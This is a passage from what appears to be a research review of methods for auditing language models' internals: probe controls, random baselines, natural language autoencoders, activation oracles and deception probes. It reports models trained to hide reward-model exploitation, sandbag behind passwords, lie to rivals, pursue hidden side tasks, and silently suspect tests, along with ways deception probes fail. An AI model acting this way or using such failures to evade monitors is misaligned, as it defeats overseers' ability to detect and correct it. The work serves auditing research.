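For the man, p is −4 and q is −2. For the woman, p is 2. Copying her p into his sentence gives p = 2 and q = −2, and reversing the map gives g = 0 and n = 2. The verb changes from "is" to "are" because the swap has moved the difference in gender into the direction that controls number. The result looks as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

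In this example, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the false rule. The swap changes neither g nor n, so the model still writes "is" where the rule predicts "are". Auditors should include swaps like this, which leave the proposed variable unchanged.

*Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such combinations in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. The researchers conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network.

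### What an untrained copy can show

A random-network baseline repeats the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model, with the same data and kind of probe or map. If the untrained copy scores as high as the trained model, the score is not evidence that training created the property. With this baseline, an auditor would not have treated the 100% on the name task as a discovery about a trained Pythia model.

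Equal scores for the trained and untrained models don't show that the trained model lacks the property. The eight-layer map was almost perfect on both versions of the largest Pythia model, although only the trained one could do the task. A trained model can also score lower than its untrained copy, as the two smallest models did. An auditor who sees either result should repeat the analysis with simpler probes or maps, or with a stricter split between training and test data.

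A higher score on the trained model is not conclusive either, because training can make activations easier to read in general. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, an MLP probe learned far more of the random tags from the trained model than from the untrained one, although neither could contain them. Comparing the gap between trained and untrained scores for the real property with the same gap for a control task would help separate this general effect from what the model learned about the property.

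The result also depends on which weights the researcher resets. The ELMo comparisons kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so they tested what those layers had learned. Resetting all the weights tests the effect of training as a whole. Neither baseline tests what the model does with a property, so a gap in probe results between the trained and reset networks cannot establish that the model uses it.

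### Nonlinear interventions that never see the answer

An intervention can be nonlinear without being trained on the model's answers. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared linear and nonlinear interventions in BERT. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys".

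For the nonlinear interventions, the researchers trained an MLP probe to predict the subject's number from the activations at the gap. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe predicted the opposite number, limiting how far each activation could move. The probe learned only from labels for the subject, so it could not learn which activations produce which verb.

Separate "validation" probes, trained on different sentences, judged the result by two measures:

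- Completeness is how fully the intervention changed the target property. When the aim is to make the subject plural, it equals the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards.
- Selectivity is how little the intervention changed other properties, in this case the number of the distracting noun.

This is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, because it measures the side effects of an intervention and involves no control task. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

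reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 has a reliability of 0.72. One that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0.

Every method gave up some selectivity for completeness, and the more reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more. In the 2024 version, nonlinear interventions were more reliable in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Canby and colleagues write that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable".

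This doesn't conflict with the results on untrained networks. Those maps learned from the answers they were supposed to produce, whereas an intervention guided only by a probe can succeed by changing something the model itself responds to. The comparison between linear and nonlinear methods is uneven, though. In the 2024 version, all three nonlinear methods tried to reverse the property, but only one of the three linear methods did. The other two tried to remove it, and removal was far less reliable in general.

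The measures also rely on probes, which brings back the original difficulty. A small intervention might change the validation probe's output in the same way as the first probe's without changing the information the model uses. Canby and colleagues obtained similar results with linear and MLP validation probes, and the effects on BERT's behaviour make this explanation less likely. They tested one model on one task with two yes-or-no properties.

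### Refitting the probe after removing a direction

Researchers often test whether a model needs a property by removing the direction that a linear probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w·h)w

They take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still there.

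Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). If the model also reads the first copy, it fails even though y is still present. If it reads the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change even though it needs y. A new probe trained on the changed activations can still recover y, which shows that the intervention didn't remove the information.

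Jiang ran this check on small networks that track a running state. In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after refitting. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, probe accuracy for parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

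Jiang then removed directions one at a time, fitting a new linear probe after each removal, until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. The table gives averages over four training runs. "Loss" is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared, and the last column shows the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In the permutation task, the model tracks the order of three objects.

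| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.50) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.17) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.50) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.50) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.09) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

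On parity and permutations, the two Mamba-2 results are the clearest evidence that the models needed these properties. Removing a single direction would have suggested otherwise, since it had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. The LSTM also lost almost all its performance, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so by Jiang's own standard this result doesn't show that the LSTM failed because it lacked the property. For bracket depth, even removing 100 random directions did great damage, because the layer has only 128 activations. With 32 directions removed, the loss was 0.829, compared with 0.038 for random ones.

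Two pretrained models fine-tuned for parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 on the task, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were removed instead. Removal was again incomplete, as only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned networks that Jiang tested this way reached chance within the budget of 256 directions.

One small Mamba network was an exception. After removing 23 directions, a new linear probe scored at chance on parity (0.514), yet the network solved the task as well as before. It may have carried parity along another path, or stored it at that layer in a form that linear probes cannot read. Jiang's method removes only what linear probes can read, and Jiang cites earlier work in which protection against one nonlinear probe did not work against another. An auditor could also refit an MLP probe, but if it recovered the property, the auditor would again have to check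 whether the probe had computed the property itself.

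## Language models used as probes

An MLP probe starts from random weights, so anything it can do with a property comes from its labelled examples. Some audits now use a far more expressive probe, a second language model that takes activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them in words. Such a decoder may be able to read nonlinear encodings, but it also has general knowledge from its own training. If it can decode "France" from the activations of the model under study (the target model), it can supply "Paris" from that knowledge.

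### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published one such method in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The method trains two language models together. The verbaliser is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt in which one activation vector replaces a token's embedding, and it writes four or five short passages about that vector. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the vector. It tries to predict the vector from the verbaliser's text alone.

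If h is the activation vector, scaled to length 1, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction, then

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

fraction of variance explained (FVE) = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always predicting h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations at that point, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
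2. The verbaliser describes new activations, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to its style after the first stage.

The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

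Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training, sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on classification for Opus 4.6). The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores are therefore useful for comparing stages of training, but they do not show that the method reveals anything beyond the text.

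They also report that the explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat through training. On a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. These findings cover only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

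### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is good evidence that the method can generate useful hypotheses, because the researchers confirmed their suspicion independently by examining the training data.

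In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

The audit also looked for cases in which the model suspected a test without saying so. The researchers ran the verbaliser on 50 random tokens per response and counted a response as "aware" if any explanation mentioned being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were counted as aware, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two were counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left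 it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state that records benchmark formatting or artificial prompts would pass these checks as well as a belief about being tested would. The two flagged coding sessions fit that reading. Steering, another check, is also inconclusive. Awareness rose when the researchers added a vector for "being tested" to every layer, but these included the layer the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may only have been reading the added vector.

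Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit, and hide that it was exploiting, known biases in the reward models that score responses during training. It had learned about these biases from synthetic documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Auditing agents using the autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them do so.

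However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. It might decode only "chocolate in a recipe", one of the biases, from the activations and supply the rest from its weights. The output would still help an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it would not show that the activations at that token contained the idea. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two explanations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report that comparison.

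### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question that the auditor chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four target models to accept activations alongside ordinary text. For the open models, they used about a million training examples:

- 600,000 asked for the tokens just before or after the activations.
- 336,000 asked yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, for example whether a review was positive.
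- 64,000 asked about the assistant's instructions, given activations from a conversation.

They then audited models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%, on hidden instructions that a Llama model had decoded from its prompt. It scored 2 out of 5 on models fine-tuned to give bad advice in one field, about the same as an existing method for comparing models. A score of 2 means roughly that the auditor identified the field but not that the advice was bad.

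The secret-word result is strong evidence that the oracle gets information from the target model. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so its weights could not contain the secrets, and the prompts did not contain them either. If all 20 models receive the same prompts, a decoder that used only the text would answer the same way for each model, so its accuracy could average at most 5%.

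The oracles are still unreliable. According to Karvonen and colleagues, they often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they gave answers too vague to be falsifiable and confidently made up details when researchers pressed for them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reduced both problems by using better conversational data and activations from several layers. An auditor who can list the possible answers in advance should have the oracle score each one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that this was more accurate than the alternatives on the secret-word task and gave a more useful measure of confidence.

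### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether decoders reveal anything that the input text does not. They used six tasks from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. One decoder had the same kind of question-answering training as an oracle. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an untuned copy of the model. The baseline was the same language model given only the text and the question.

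| Target model | Text only | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On average, neither decoder beat the baseline. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for the trained decoder, and 0.76 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.84. Recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge is therefore enough for most of these tasks. Equal scores on these tasks don't show whether the decoders work this way.

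Li and colleagues then fine-tuned target models on facts about fictional people, such as their favourite food, and gave them prompts that contained little beyond a name. When the facts matched what the people's names suggested, the trained decoder got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented answers, both decoders scored zero throughout.

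In the last experiments, the decoder itself learned the invented facts. The trained decoder's scores averaged 0.24 across the six attributes when the target model had also learned the facts and 0.27 when only the decoder had, so whether the target model had learned them made no visible difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder's answers came from its own training. Part of the score may be guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

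A linear probe averaged only 0.25 on the same facts, so the facts may have been hard for any decoder to find. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of the test and got a more positive result. Their oracles averaged about 14% accuracy on the open models, where untuned copies averaged 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so guessing would rarely do much better than 5%. The oracles had never been shown the facts, so they must have read some of them from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong.

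*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) later applied the text-only test to behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers collected surprising responses and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would matter. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not make its predictions better than those of an agent that saw only the transcript. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

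### Controls for a decoder with its own knowledge

Hewitt and Liang's random labels are a poor control when the decoder is a language model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether activations encode a country's currency. On the real task, the decoder can read the country's name from the activations and recall its currency. On the control task, each country has a random currency, which the decoder can learn only from the training examples. Selectivity would partly reflect the decoder's own knowledge, so a high value would be no evidence about the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared real with randomised labels, but only to choose how strongly to scale the activations they inserted.

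A text-only decoder measures that knowledge directly. Li and colleagues included one, as did the study of prompt edits. It should be at least as capable as the decoder that reads activations, and should receive everything the target model received.

Another control swaps activations between inputs while keeping the question fixed. If the answer stays the same, it came from the question or from the decoder's default outputs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, applied this control to written explanations. For example, they asked a separate model who lent the book and gave it the explanation for either "Alice lent Bob a book" or "Bob lent Alice a book". The matching explanation made the right answer more likely, and its advantage over the swapped one roughly doubled early in training. The explanations therefore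 contain details specific to their input. But this swap changes the text along with the activations, so it cannot show whether the decoder extracts anything from the activations that isn't in the text.

Keeping the text fixed and changing the target model tests whether a verbaliser's answers depend on the model or only on the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbaliser to three fine-tuned versions of the same model, each with a different secret word, and got three different answers for the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which should remove much of what both models encode about the text. The verbaliser then recovered the secret word for most of the models,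 but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting broadly misaligned models.

For an ordinary production model, an auditor could use an earlier checkpoint for comparison. The auditor could also use a randomly initialised target, but would have to train a new decoder for it, and the main experiments in these studies do not include such a target. Karvonen and colleagues used untuned copies as decoders, and comparing the oracle with them shows what its training added.

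### Whether accurate reconstruction keeps statements true

Reconstruction seems to offer a check that oracles lack, since a false description ought to produce the wrong activations. The loss does not work that way. For vectors of length 1,

‖h − R(z)‖² = 2 − 2h·R(z)

Let μ(z) be the average of all the activations for which the verbaliser writes z. The best reconstruction points in the direction of μ(z), and Lek and colleagues show that its expected loss is

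2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The reconstructor's accuracy depends on which activations lead to the text, but not on what the text means. If a verbaliser swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, a retrained reconstructor could do exactly as well as before. Only the first training stage and the penalty on changes in wording discourage such swaps.

Zhang and Turner came close to running that experiment in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They initialised an autoencoder with deliberately bad guesses about each text. After reinforcement learning, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normally initialised one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In normally initialised autoencoders, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

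When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, they also found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Some of these claims may correctly describe the target model's predictions of what comes next, which the preceding text cannot confirm, so the share that misdescribes the activations could be lower. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on the Claude models. Neither result suggests that more training makes the claims more accurate.

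A reconstructor might still help to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder with false alternatives, one at a time, and reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because a related control had only a 28% detection rate for a topic known to be present. Even if the replacement test caught just 28% of the claims that affect reconstruction, the true share would be about 7%.

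Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested both whether an explanation identifies its activation and whether it describes that activation correctly. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the right one higher only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. An autoencoder can therefore pass the swapped-activation control perfectly with almost no check on whether its individual claims are true.

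The verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop private meanings for words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE. However, in small synthetic tests where the truth was known, Dingeto found that the reconstructor relied on false wording in all five standard training runs. A second reconstructor, trained without any of the verbaliser's output, mostly ignored that wording but still responded to true claims. An independent reconstructor would therefore expose private meanings, but not false details that neither reconstructor uses.

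In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks, so the autoencoder with the highest FVE is not necessarily the best for an audit.

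## Deception probes and a sandbagging audit: errors that random labels do not expose

If the training data contain a confound, a probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property. Suppose every dishonest answer in a dataset comes after an instruction to lie, and every honest one after an instruction to tell the truth. A linear probe that uses only the instruction gets every label right but does badly on random labels, because the instruction does not predict them. Its selectivity is therefore high, although it does not detect honesty. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations genuinely encode the target property, but this does not follow when the data are confounded.

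*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the error in a case where the right answer was known. The representation lacked the target concept but contained another feature, which the network needed for its main task. When the concept and this feature were uncorrelated in the data, a probe for the concept scored about 50%, as it should. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

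A better control keeps the suspected confound, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did when they shuffled labels within each token position. An auditor could do the same for the dataset above by shuffling the honesty labels among examples with the same instruction. Those examples all share one label, so the shuffle would change nothing and selectivity would be zero.

Deception probes are especially prone to confounds because models rarely lie spontaneously in experiments. Researchers induce the lies with instructions, roles or rewards, and these also tend to predict when the model lies.

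### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies the extreme case with a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, which gives four kinds of conversation:

| User | Secret bit (truth) | Prescribed answer |
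|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a truth probe might train it only on honest conversations, which here are those with allies. In those two rows, the columns for truth and the prescribed answer are identical. The training algorithm therefore receives the same activations and labels whichever property the researcher wants to detect, and it returns the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

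With rivals, the two columns are opposites. Let s₀ be the probe's score for a random rival conversation in which the bit is 0, and s₁ its score for one in which the bit is 1. Then

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

The truth score and the prescribed-answer score always add up to one, for any probe and any network, so a truth score of 0.1 is the same result as a prescribed-answer score of 0.9. A truth probe that scores far below chance on lies is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

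Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Each prompt assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, so a probe could not succeed only by predicting the next letter. At the final layer, linear probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give. Linear probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them. These probes had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain. They also needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

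Since the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may have been reading a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in the harder version. There is also little evidence that Gemma uses the direction these probes found. In the original game, adding that direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

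Accuracy on held-out ally conversations cannot show which property a probe detects. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions about what to tell rivals. For one wording, a probe trained under it and a probe trained under a reference wording both labelled every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, the first probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986. An auditor who trained a new probe for each wording could have concluded that the truth disappeared under some instructions, even though a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. Random labels would hardly have helped, because both probes had the same perfect accuracy on the real labels.

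### Truth, likelihood, persona and compliance

Published lie detectors have similar problems with less artificial data. In their tests of eight earlier linear probes, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth runs opposite to something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than a right one.
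- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

They also collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were true answers from the default assistant, and half were false answers from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, only the false answers followed a persona prompt, so the prompt revealed the label. They therefore also placed both the true and the false answers after the same persona prompt. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when it fits the persona.

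These are AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. Each row describes a probe by its training data.

| Training data | Personas, own prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
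| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of these probes fall below chance when both answers have the same prompt, although all of them look usable in the first column. On the compliance dataset, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception scored 0.000 on persona belief. Truth and compliance are opposites in the compliance dataset, so a probe's AUROCs for the two again add up to one. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies scored 0.032 as a truth detector and therefore 0.968 as a compliance detector.

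The new probe's training data also include questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The false answer to these questions is both compliant and likely, so neither compliance nor likelihood matches truth across the whole training set. The probe's perfect scores on the confound datasets are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no such personas.

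There are probably other confounds besides these three. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confound datasets but scored 0.171 on personas with the same prompt, so something else must have caused its errors there.

### What the text already gives away

A probe's text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the words of the input. How far the probe beats it can depend on the test data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes for harmful requests on XSTest, where safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, share alarming words with unsafe ones. On held-out types of prompt, the probes for four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text-only classifier had 0.728. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes had AUROCs of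 0.669 to 0.840, and the text classifier had 0.640.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are labeled harmless. Some of these flags may be defensible, because the harmless labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process. The probe for Qwen2.5-32B beat the text baseline by 0.20 on OR-Bench but still flagged 29% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

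Choosing another threshold does not easily fix the problem. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

Some probes do more than respond to surface wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict what a request needs, such as outside information or a calculation. They also wrote requests with misleading cues. One request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory check, but already states the number it asks for. On such requests, the probes beat the best text-based classifier by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points. The strongest text-based classifiers used word counts or a separate sentence encoder, so the margin could partly reflect how well a large language model understands text.

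For deception, the model's visible behaviour is a second useful baseline. To distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that never knew it, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) shows a model several possible answers and reads from its activations which one it recognises as correct.

| Model | Activations | Text only | Visible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 |
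| Needs a password to perform well | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 |
| Circuit-broken (a further form of concealment) | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 |

The activations scored about 0.2 higher than the text in every case, but slightly lower than behaviour on the last model. Dingeto also describes a simpler probe that scored 0.985 by reading the model's output, but fell to chance when the model's output and knowledge disagreed.

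Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, can fail because the two kinds of prompt come from different sources. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Random directions in the activations separated the two sets at about chance level, and the paper takes this as confirmation that its probes found a genuine evaluation signal. But a random direction would probably also miss a difference in topic, length or style between the two sets, so this control does not show which difference the trained probes detected.

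Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a commonly used test set that contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Surface form largely separated the two groups, and a direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Noël also reworded the prompts used to find the direction but kept their tasks identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompts moved the correlation between the awareness score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but the pattern for each wording held when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test set.

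### What a more expressive probe changes

More expressive deception probes have had mixed results on new kinds of data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four kinds of lie that differed from the training data. Averaged over the four kinds and two layers, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.47 and a quadratic probe 0.42. In one test, where the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the linear probe scored 0.13 to 0.14 and the quadratic probe 0.12 to 0.16. Scores that far below chance suggest that both probes relied on a confound whose relation to lying had reversed, though the researchers did not test this.

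Linear probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93 on the rest. These probes used activations taken after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is not exact, and they could have learned confounds specific to each set. Still, the choice of training data made far more difference than the squared terms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute 70.6% of the variation in their linear probes' performance to the pair of instructions used in training.

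Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had better results after building more varied training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest final answers and controls for length and number of messages. Many transcripts include a follow-up question about whether an earlier answer was true. The earlier answer and the reply can each be honest or dishonest, so an earlier lie does not reveal the label.

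The study tested the probes on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. For most of the larger models, four probe designs scored within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.89, and an MLP probe on the same activations reached 0.94. Two designs that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98, but they were more expressive and also received more information. The study does not establish whether the MLP's gain came from a nonlinear encoding or from its own computation. False positives remained a problem in long sessions unless the follow-up question specifically mentioned a hidden side task.

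Hollinsworth and colleagues also ruled out the text as an explanation in one test. Two models with different hidden goals gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The researchers' most expressive probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. In a wider test with eight such models, however, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question about its honesty worked about as well as this probe (median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908).

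None of these studies directly measured whether expressivity makes a probe more or less dependent on a confound, so what follows is inference. If a confound predicts every training label, a wider probe can fit the labels perfectly by reading the confound, and training does not push it toward the target. A wider probe can also use confounds that a linear probe cannot read.

Counterexamples in the training data change this. Suppose the instruction predicts honesty in 90% of examples, and the activations encode honesty itself only nonlinearly. A linear probe that detects the instruction is right 90% of the time. An MLP probe can do better by detecting honesty, so the wider probe family would reduce the confounding in this case. It could not if no efficient training procedure can find the property, as with Haralambiev's pseudorandom triggers at layers before the model has computed them.

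A probe's correct readout can still mislead an audit. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer and the user's role together determine the truth. As in the Othello case, an MLP can combine the two but a linear probe cannot. An MLP trained on both allies and rivals could therefore report the truth even if the activations contained only the role and the prescribed answer. The linear probe's perfect score is stronger evidence that the activations encode the truth more directly.

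### Five models and a blind audit

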